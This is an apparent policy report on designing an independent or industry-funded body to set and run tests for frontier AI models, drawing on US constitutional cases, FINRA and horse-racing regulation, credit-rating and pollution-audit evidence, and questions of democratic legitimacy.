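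For now, staff are harder to dismiss than their leaders. Civil service law gives most federal employees considerable protection, but it exempts posts that influence policy. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule extends this exemption to tens of thousands more jobs. Congress could specify that the people who design and run tests don't make policy, although a future court might decide that the president can dismiss them anyway. These staff would be safer still at a research centre outside the government, working under a multi-year contract.

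The White House would probably also review the agency's draft rules, since the president extended such review to many independent agencies in 2025. A public record of changes during review would at least show whether officials had weakened a threshold that the testers recommended.

### What the other designs can keep

An advisory commission could have nearly all the independence that the agency loses. Congress could choose its members, give them six-year terms, and allow their dismissal only for unfitness, after the notice and chance to reply that the Court said Trump owed Cook. It could also place the commission in the legislative branch, alongside GAO. The commission could then hire its own scientists, test models and publish the results without White House approval.

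A commission whose members are chosen by Congress would have trouble getting information from an unwilling developer. Congress can demand information to help it write laws, and could probably let the commission do the same. But in *Buckley* the Supreme Court ruled that members chosen by Congress can't go to court to enforce the law, so the commission would have to rely on voluntary access or on an executive agency willing to sue for it. Congress also couldn't require developers to follow the commission's recommendations, because they would then be binding rules and the commission's members would need a superior who answered to the president.

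A body in the judicial branch could have a similar degree of independence, but only for a narrow job. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, describes the Sentencing Commission's place in that branch as unusual but not unprecedented, because the centre and the courts' administrative office occupy comparable positions. All three bodies help courts do their work. A similar body could reasonably set standards for the AI tools that judges use, or for AI-generated evidence, but setting release standards for developers would be well outside that role.

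Under the last design, a commission drafts standards as independently as an advisory body would, but they take effect only if Congress passes them and the president signs them, or Congress overrides his veto. North Carolina's sentencing commission works in much the same way. This design has the strongest democratic basis of the four, and even Scalia would have had little reason to object, since Congress would be making the law. But it would be far too slow for test tasks. If the commission sent Congress a new hacking test every quarter, most of them would be obsolete before Congress voted.

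Congress could act faster by promising a vote within, say, 60 days and allowing no amendments, as it has done for trade agreements. Each chamber can change its own procedures, so the promise would last only as long as the majority wanted it to. The federal Sentencing Commission avoids the delay because its amendments take effect unless Congress stops them. An independent AI commission couldn't safely copy that rule, because its standards would bind private companies without approval from anyone under the president's control.

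A commission could instead send its tests to an executive agency, which would have 30 days to adopt them or publish its reasons for refusing. The agency's head would make the final decision, as the Health Secretary does with the doctors' task force. The president could still block a test by dismissing that official, but the commission's version would already be public.

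## Can an industry-funded body write binding standards?

A private organisation funded by AI developers could write the tests and pass marks, provided a government agency has final approval. American courts care mainly about who controls such a body, not who funds it. Funding still matters, because there is good evidence that assessors are more lenient with the companies that hire them.

### Coal and horse racing

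The private non-delegation doctrine, which comes largely from two cases about coal, limits how far Congress may hand government power to private parties. A 1935 law let companies producing more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal negotiate maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and imposed those limits on the other companies. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that some companies could regulate their own competitors. A law that let the three largest AI developers set a pass mark for everyone else would have the same fault.

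Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". The doctrine hardly mattered for decades afterwards. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), described it as practically dead in courts and universities.

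A dispute over horse racing has helped to revive it. In 2020 Congress asked a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, found this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules. According to *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, all three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have accepted its rule-making system.

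They disagree about enforcement. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, explained why the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers on 11 June. The Authority and its contractor can investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. In one case, investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had been banned two weeks earlier. They fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. The FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but Duncan wrote that this comes too late. The penalty usually applies in the meantime, and many people settle before the FTC sees the case.

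The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its rule-making power to control enforcement, for instance by forbidding overbroad subpoenas. Duncan replied that an agency can't use a rule to change the division of labour that Congress wrote into the statute. His argument is strongest on lawsuits, because the statute lets the Authority sue and gives the FTC no part in the decision.

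The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the law still applies in most of its territory. Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the other side's response was due by 28 August, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). FBT Gibbons expects the justices to take up the dispute. Congress could write an AI law without waiting for them, because it could avoid the problem by requiring an agency to approve each search, fine and lawsuit.

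### The challenges to FINRA

FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis uses as a model for an AI standards body, has been fighting similar cases. In 2023 it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine would have had to stop trading, because most brokers must belong to FINRA.

In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, DC, in an opinion by Judge Patricia Millett, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC could review the decision. In the passage that the law firm Katten quotes, the court found only that Alpine would probably win its challenge to being expelled without government supervision. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a later review couldn't undo the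 closure of the business. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

Refusing to pass a frontier model is more like an expulsion than a fine, because the developer can't recover the lost months even if a later review overturns the refusal. A private AI body would therefore probably need the agency to review its refusals before they took effect.

FINRA's fines also face a legal challenge. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes the case of Eric Smith, who argued that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. The Sixth Circuit ruled against him on 16 June but raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury. Those doubts probably stem partly from *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the SEC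 itself seeks fines. Bantz's *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit refused to rehear Smith's case in July.

Frank Black has brought another challenge, now before the Fourth Circuit. His case took ten years to go through FINRA and the SEC and left him and his North Carolina firm with penalties of more than $70,000. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which filed a brief supporting him, argues in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that FINRA can't call itself private to escape constitutional limits while using government power. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a similar challenge. FINRA's power to punish is therefore less secure than its power to propose rules.

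### What the agency would have to control

The Supreme Court most recently ruled on delegating government power to private bodies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company helps the FCC run its subsidy fund by projecting how much money the fund will need. The justices accepted this because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its figures before they take effect. They also noted that the company makes no policy and is "just doing arithmetic".

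The cases suggest that an AI standards body would need more supervision as it moved from fairly mechanical measurement, such as counting how often a model breaks into a simulated network, to policy decisions, such as how many break-ins are too many.

| What the private body does | What the agency must be able to do | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests and report scores | Check the results and correct them | *Consumers' Research* |
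| Propose tests and pass marks | Approve, reject or rewrite them because it disagrees with the policy | *Adkins* and the first horse-racing ruling |
| Refuse to pass a model | Review the refusal before it takes effect | *Alpine* |
| Investigate, search and fine | Approve each step, or at least be able to take over | Fifth Circuit; the Sixth asks for less |
| Sue a developer | Bring the case itself | Fifth Circuit; the Sixth asks for less |

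Duncan also pointed out that the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition, while the FTC has none of these powers over the racing authority. He gave no opinion on whether these powers are enough to make FINRA constitutional, but an AI law would be safer if it gave the supervising agency all three.

The agency must also be able to review updates as quickly as the body needs to make them. The FTC has 60 days to decide on a proposed racing rule. A review that long would take up most of the time between quarterly updates to a test. A layered standard would help, because the agency could approve the upper layers in public and let the body replace individual tasks. Agency staff could inspect held-out tasks in confidence.

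A court mostly asks whether the agency has the power to overrule the body, not how often it uses that power. An agency with three AI specialists might satisfy the doctrine and still approve everything the body sent. To supervise the body properly, the agency would need staff who could design the tests themselves, which weakens the argument that government should use a private body because government lacks such staff.

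### Why an executive order isn't enough

All these arrangements depend on a statute. An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can't impose a duty on a private company unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that the self-regulator the administration considered in July would have come under the SEC. Kahn described the SEC as the only agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulators. That overlooks the FTC, which oversees the self-regulator for horse racing. Neither agency's authority covers the release of AI models, so the SEC's approval of a hacking test would be only a statement of opinion.

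A president could still pressure developers to join, for example by denying government contracts to those that didn't. But a developer that stayed out would break no law by ignoring the body's standards, and the next president could revoke the executive order. Such an order could usefully set up a trial period, as long as nobody mistook the body's standards for binding rules.

### *Free Enterprise Fund* and the choice of directors

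A body set up as private can still be part of the government in law. Congress made the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, a private non-profit so that it could pay more than the government does. By 2010 its chair earned $673,000 a year and its other four members $547,000 each. But the SEC appoints all five, and the parties in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

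The case began when the board criticised a small Nevada accounting firm. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, a campaign group, argued that the president had too little control over the board. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for serious failings, and the justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that two layers of protection from dismissal were too many. It let the board continue but removed its members' protection, so the SEC has since been able to dismiss them at will. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will too.

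This supports the case for a specialist overseer with high salaries and industry funding, but offers less support for one independent of the White House. Under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a corporation counts as part of the government if a special law created it for public purposes and the government keeps the permanent right to appoint most of its directors. An AI body with a government-appointed majority would meet that test. Its directors would need constitutionally valid appointments and would be vulnerable to dismissal by the President.

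A body that chose its own directors could stay private and keep them free of presidential control, but the agency would have to supervise its work more closely. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues against even this option, on the grounds that directors who hold significant federal power are federal officers whatever Congress calls their organisation. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, but if the Supreme Court accepts the argument, an AI standards body that appoints its own directors could no longer write binding rules.

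### Evidence from credit ratings

This legal supervision does not prevent a body from being too lenient with the companies that fund it. Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest analogy. Credit ratings grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and until the 1970s investors paid for most of them. Moody's began charging the companies that issued corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

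*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. During those four years, when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The bonds and the economy were the same for both agencies, so the change in who paid is the most likely explanation.

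The consequences were much worse with mortgage securities, which were harder to assess. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US investigation, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received its top rating that year. The agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so payment wasn't the only cause. AI assessors could likewise be honest but wrong, which is a reason to check their methods as well as their finances.

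### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

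About half the plants, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee meant to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to who the auditors were.

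Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The regulator already punished extreme violations, so accurate reports put those plants at risk of penalties.

Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the surprise checks, the fixed fee or the accuracy bonus. Assessing frontier AI also differs from auditing pollution. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again in an afternoon, but a judgement that a developer's safeguards are "adequate" has no true reading to compare it with. A famous AI assessor may also have more of a reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. The experiment is most relevant to the parts of an AI assessment that someone else can repeat, such as counting successes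 in 153 attempts.

### What this means for a standards body and for IVOs

An industry-funded standards body is less exposed to this problem than an assessor that each developer hires, because no single developer chooses it. But it depends on only a few funders. If five developers each supplied a fifth of a $100 million budget and one stopped paying, the body would lose $20 million. That is a real threat while membership is voluntary, but a statute requiring every developer to pay would mostly remove it.

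Compulsory fees have not ended complaints about FINRA. Kahn reports that whistleblowers accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large firms. He also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk brokerages in a year when FINRA gave it to none. SLCG advises securities litigators, so it has an interest in finding fault. Small firms such as Black's complain that FINRA is too harsh. Both complaints could be fair if FINRA is tougher on firms whose fees it needs less, but this evidence is too thin to prove that.

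Under the FRONTIER Act, the very largest developers would choose and pay licensed assessors, called IVOs, which is closer to Gujarat's old system. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, expects competition to improve the assessors' methods and wants them to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Several assessors have an advantage over a single official test because the others need not repeat one assessor's mistake.

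Credit rating agencies also competed, though, and competition didn't make their ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third large agency. As Fitch gained business in an industry, Moody's and S&P gave companies in that industry higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

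Losing a licence after a disaster is also a weak threat if disasters are rare. Suppose a lenient IVO raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its client from 1% to 3%. The risk to the public would triple, but the IVO would still have about an 86% chance of collecting fees for five years without a catastrophe. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early. The most useful addition would probably be surprise checks like Gujarat's. If five developers each needed two IVO reports a year, the government could choose two of the ten at random and repeat parts of them at a fairly modest cost.

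### Separating the money from the choice

The simplest remedy is a pooled levy, in which developers pay into a common fund by a fixed formula and the body pays the assessors from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on such payment models, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

The funding formula could provoke lawsuits. The racing authority used a formula weighted towards prize money until Churchill Downs, the company behind the Kentucky Derby, sued over a bill of roughly $2 million. In April 2026 a federal court found the formula arbitrary, according to FBT Gibbons, and the authority now charges for each horse that starts a race. AI developers would have similar arguments. A levy on revenue would spare a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, while a fee per model would penalise a company that releases many small ones.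 Basing the levy on a developer's AI spending seems fairer, and Congress could put the formula in the statute to discourage lawsuits.

If the body assigns assessors to developers at random, an assessor can't win its next contract by writing a favorable report. This could work even with three qualified assessors. But an assessor needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, and each new assessor adds another group of people who know the developer's secrets. Assignments of two or three years would reduce both problems. The body would also have to exclude assessors who sell other services to the same developer, which might leave no eligible assessors in a small field such as biological weapons.

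An assessor who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to upset it now, so Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves between assessors and developers, in both directions. Long periods could do harm, because most people who know how to draw out a frontier model's full ability have worked for a developer or may want to. Six months or a year of paid leave after quitting would be easier to accept than a ban. Nguyen and colleagues would also offer scholarships in return for service and build careers in evaluation, so that fewer people treat it as a step toward a job at a developer.

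FINRA's board already has more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest, shifting the board's priorities. Rules on members' investments and consulting would slow this. A public majority still can't do much if the board depends on industry staff to explain the results, so it would need its own technical advisers.

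### The case for industry money

Developers have the money, computers and people that evaluation needs, and they can supply them sooner than Congress can. A body with its own income could also keep working when an administration lost interest in testing or disliked the results, as happened to CAISI.

Attracting talent depends partly on pay, but the source of the money matters little. Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted strong researchers with public funds, and the PCAOB paid high salaries from compulsory fees. A levy could do the same for an AI standards body without giving developers control over it. Computing power is harder to replace, and a developer that lends its own machines can slow down or watch the tests. Funding agreements should guarantee a fixed amount of computing power for several years and let the body decide how to use it.

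Nguyen and colleagues would allow no industry money for writing the specifications, but would let developers fund shared testing tools. This division makes sense because writing specifications costs far less than running the tests. Thirty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, less than CAISI had in 2026. Companies also have less room to bias a shared tool whose code every assessor can inspect. They could still neglect tools that might embarrass them, so the people who write the specifications should decide which tools to build.

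## Is it legitimate for one body to write, test and judge?

A standards body could be hard to defend in a democracy even if it satisfied the courts and stayed independent of its funders. The experts who run it would be unelected, yet they would decide how much danger everyone else has to live with. If they also tested the models and ruled on the results, they would be judging their own work.

### Value judgements in a technical standard

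Suppose a model passes a hacking test if it succeeds in no more than three of 153 attempts. Setting that limit takes more than statistics, because the drafters must first decide whether it is worse to approve a dangerous model or to hold back a safe one, and statisticians have no more authority on that question than anyone else.

Defining harm involves similar choices. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, so a model that helped criminals kill 400 people in ten separate attacks, 40 in each, could fall below it.

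*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that older industries are more open about the risks they accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which don't express the probability of harm.

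Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model were 10% riskier than the last, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the risk would be 2.6 times as high.

Developers now make most judgements about acceptable risk, so a standards body would be taking these decisions from companies, not from voters. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), AI developers set their risk tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose. For at least one developer, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that the company had consulted the public on how much risk to accept. In a survey cited in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial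 Intelligence* (2025), between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the limits.

Few airline passengers seem to mind that unelected officials also chose aviation's one-in-a-billion figure, but passengers choose to fly and can look up how often aircraft crash. A patient in a hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model involved, and AI models have no long safety record to reassure anyone.

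### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens taking part in decisions or choosing their representatives, while output legitimacy comes from solving problems effectively. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made, including whether decision-makers work openly, consult outsiders and answer for their choices.

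The public has little say in an expert body's decisions, so the body's legitimacy has to come from its procedure and results. A central bank can point to the inflation rate, but an AI standards body would have trouble showing results. A year without a catastrophe might mean that the standard worked or that nobody attempted an attack, so for its first few years the body's legitimacy would depend mostly on its procedure.

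Poor procedure can also discredit good results. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) applies Schmidt's categories to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, and to MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Anyone can read and contribute to the protocol's code, but the foundation caps top-tier membership and restricts who sits on its board, and outsiders have few ways to hold the protocol's leaders accountable. Following Schmidt, the paper warns that an illegitimate process could undermine even a protocol that improved security.

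Congress could make up for some of the missing participation by setting the level of risk itself. Suppose it allowed a model to cause one catastrophe every thousand years on average. The experts might estimate that ten groups a year would each attempt one break-in with the model's help, and that one in 100 successful break-ins would end in catastrophe. The model could then succeed in at most 1% of attempts. If 100 groups a year tried, the limit would be 0.1%.

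Nobody knows the number of attackers that precisely, so experts who wanted a lenient pass mark could obey Congress and still get one. Legislators may also not want to vote for an acceptable number of deaths. They might find it easier to set two limits, as in British nuclear safety, and let the experts require whatever precautions are reasonable for risks in between.

The body could also publish its reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people often treat audits, benchmarks and risk scores as proof that a system is acceptable, even though the public may still reject the authority behind them. If the body published an attack success rate of 2%, it would also have to explain why it considered 2% tolerable, how many attackers it had assumed and which mistake it had tried harder to avoid. Critics could then dispute the value judgement without disputing the measurement.

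Public comment is useful for finding errors and neglected arguments, but it doesn't reveal what most people want, because commenters are self-selected, and it can't settle every disagreement. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma for the European standards bodies, which the EU asked to write standards on bias in AI. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but groups with opposing interests may never agree. In January 2025 a draft European Commission decision told the standards bodies to gather expertise in fundamental rights, which would improve their knowledge but wouldn't give them a mandate.

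The last safeguard is a legislature that can overrule the experts, as Congress did when it rejected the Sentencing Commission's proposal on crack cocaine. That worked because anyone could understand a change in the length of a prison sentence. Few members of Congress would notice that a standards body had halved the computing power allowed in a hacking test, although the change might let a much more dangerous model pass. The body would therefore have to tell Congress, in plain language, whenever a technical change altered the risk it was accepting.

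### *Withrow v. Larkin*

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the objection that nobody should judge their own cause in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). In 1973, Wisconsin's medical board, whose members were practising physicians, investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions at an office in Milwaukee. It held a closed hearing that Larkin and his lawyer could attend, but they couldn't cross-examine witnesses. The board then called a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence over allegations that, among other things, he had worked under another name and let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions.

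A federal court stopped the second hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Byron White wrote that officials should be presumed honest, and that combining investigation and judgement doesn't by itself violate due process. A judge who finds enough evidence for an arrest warrant can still preside at the trial, since the two decisions involve different questions.

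White allowed exceptions. An official can't judge a case if they have a personal financial stake in the outcome or have been the target of abuse from one of the parties. A court can also step in when the facts of a case make the risk of unfairness intolerable. An AI panel that included employees of rival developers would probably fall under the financial exception, because their companies could profit from a competitor's delay.

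Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call *Withrow* "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and complain that agencies routinely do things that would be unconstitutional in a court. Critics also have some support from *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a judge couldn't hear a death-penalty case after earlier approving the prosecution's request for that penalty. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that this ruling raises a substantial question about part of the combination that *Withrow* allowed, although *Williams* didn't concern agencies. *Withrow* remains the accepted rule for now.

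### Separation inside an agency

Congress requires more separation than the Constitution does. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency can't help decide that case or a factually related one. The official who presides over the hearing can't report to the investigators or prosecutors. An appeals court explained in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* that the rule is meant to minimise the unfairness of combining these jobs in one agency.

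The rule has exceptions that matter for an AI body. Agency heads are exempt, so they can approve a charge and later rule on it. Decisions on initial licences are also exempt. A new model's first approval would probably count as one, so the staff who tested the model could lawfully help decide whether to release it. The rule also covers only formal proceedings, in which the law requires a hearing and a decision on the record. To keep testers and deciders apart, Congress would have to require it in the AI statute.

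Separating these roles needn't take many resources. After Larkin's first court victory, the Wisconsin board began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others away from it. An AI body could let testers present their results at a hearing and answer the developer's questions, but bar them from advising the people who decide. The drafters could publicly explain what the standard means, so that the developer hears it too.

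These rules mainly protect the accused. They do less to protect the public from a body that is too easy on itself. If a model passes every test and then helps someone attack a hospital, the body can blame the attacker, the hospital or the developer's monitoring. It can also admit that its tests missed the danger, but its staff have the least incentive to reach that conclusion, and they hold most of the evidence.

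### A separate investigator

Air safety had the same problem. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board investigated crashes and could also rule on whether to suspend the pilots involved. In one case it blamed a crash on pilot error and then heard that pilot's appeal against his suspension. An appeals court allowed this in 1962, and Justice White cited the ruling in *Withrow v. Larkin*.

Congress eventually separated accident investigation from rule-making. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress created the board in 1967 as an independent agency within the new Department of Transportation and moved it out of the department in 1974. The department's own rules and operations could contribute to an accident, so Congress wanted an investigator that was "totally separate and independent". The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends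 changes, while regulators such as the FAA write the rules.

By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations and closed about 12,700 of them. Recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases. This is the board's own figure, and it doesn't show how long the changes took or how much they helped. But it suggests an investigator can be influential without power over the regulator.

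An AI investigator could examine serious incidents, including whether the standard was at fault, and the standards body could be required to publish a reply within, say, 90 days. The investigator would have far fewer cases than the NTSB, which has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents, so a small permanent staff and a list of outside specialists might be enough. However, an investigator separate from the regulator can still be open to influence from the White House. The president nominates all five members of the NTSB.

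### Three institutions instead of one

Nguyen and colleagues would go further, not only keeping industry money out of the specifications but also dividing the routine work between institutions from the start. One institution would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Another, perhaps the engineering consortium MLCommons, which maintains AI benchmarks, would look after the shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. For this role, Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

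Giving the evaluator its own employer and budget would separate the functions more strongly than a rule about who may advise whom, because the evaluator would have little reason to protect the specification. The proposal leaves open who would decide whether a model may be released. The table compares the proposal with a hybrid that keeps all three functions under one management.

| | Hybrid | Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy |
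|---|---|---|
| Speed | Testers can report a fault to the drafters the same day | Findings have to pass between organisations |
| Learning | Drafters see the raw results but may defend their own text | Evaluators have no text to defend, but drafters may see only summaries |
| Cost | One management and one secure site | Several managements and secure sites, with industry paying for the tools |
| Accountability | One leader to blame, who also controls the evidence | Failures are harder to hide, but each institution can blame another |

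The loss of speed could be serious. If the specification writers and the toolmakers each met monthly, fixing a fault could take two months, one for a new specification and another for new software. Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release about two models in that time. Giving the toolmakers standing permission to fix faulty tasks would remove much of the delay, provided the specification writers could reverse a bad fix.

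It is harder to compare how well the arrangements learn from mistakes. The Sentencing Commission's work on crack cocaine is good evidence that a hybrid can correct itself, but doing so was less embarrassing for the commission because it had taken the original ratio from Congress. An AI body would be criticising tests it had designed itself. Separate evaluators would find faults in those tests more readily, as long as they had to give the drafters the full results.

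The shortage of experts favours the hybrid, particularly at first. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so their plan would spread a small number of experts across several new organisations. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government provide the independent checks until a private market for them develops. The government would keep the final authority to set and enforce standards, and restricting a model would require a fair, clearly defined procedure.

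A single final authority would reduce the risk that institutions blame each other. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) treat building, checking and stopping a system as separate powers, and complain that no structure connects them today. They want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision. A record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and why, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. With this record, investigators could trace a mistake through three institutions almost as easily as through one.

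### Secret evidence

Secrecy weakens several of these safeguards. Voters can't judge reasons they never see, and outsiders can't comment on a classified threshold. Secrecy also weakens the legal case for combining functions. White noted that Larkin's lawyer had attended the closed hearing and knew what evidence the board had heard. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a judge had questioned witnesses in secret and then convicted them, partly on impressions that nobody could test by cross-examination.

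A developer that fails a classified test may not know what its model did. The body could let a lawyer and a technical expert with security clearances examine the evidence on the developer's behalf, and let a judge see it on appeal. That would help the developer more than the public, which would still have to trust people it can't question.

As a sensible minimum, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that officials may classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. A public summary would show who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. Officials would have to say why they were withholding anything and for how long. Applied to Executive Order 14409, this rule would let the government keep the hacking tasks secret but require it to reveal how many models it had reviewed and who had decided that each one qualified.

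### A remit confined to security

Most of the proposed bodies would focus on catastrophic dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public wouldn't trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some support for this. When asked to choose their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% of respondents chose safety and security, 35% chose economic effects such as job losses, and 35% chose social effects such as fake content.

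A narrow remit has advantages, though. Testers can count break-ins, but no test before release can show how many jobs a model will destroy, and it would make little sense to set a pass mark for unemployment. Ziosi and colleagues also consider capability thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. If a body could block models over any social harm, it would have very broad discretion, and the objection to unelected experts would be much stronger.

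Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest organisations and protect the funding for assessments of rights such as privacy. The body could publish those assessments without using them to stop a release. Legislators and existing agencies would get better evidence about harms to these rights and would still decide what to do about them.

### Allied governments

Nguyen and colleagues also expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Those governments have a recent reason for caution, because in June the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from two Anthropic models without publishing its evidence.

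The proposal would also reserve seats for allied governments, partly for commercial reasons. A certificate that foreign buyers trusted would help American models compete abroad with cheaper ones. But letting foreign officials vote on binding American rules would probably raise constitutional problems, so these seats might have to be advisory. Allies might also prefer test evidence to a seat. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models, and an agreement to repeat some of each other's tests would let each country check the other's work.

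Americans seem fairly open to sharing control of advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate it. The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half preferred a multinational or public-private partnership, although most respondents had also said that American leadership in AI was important.

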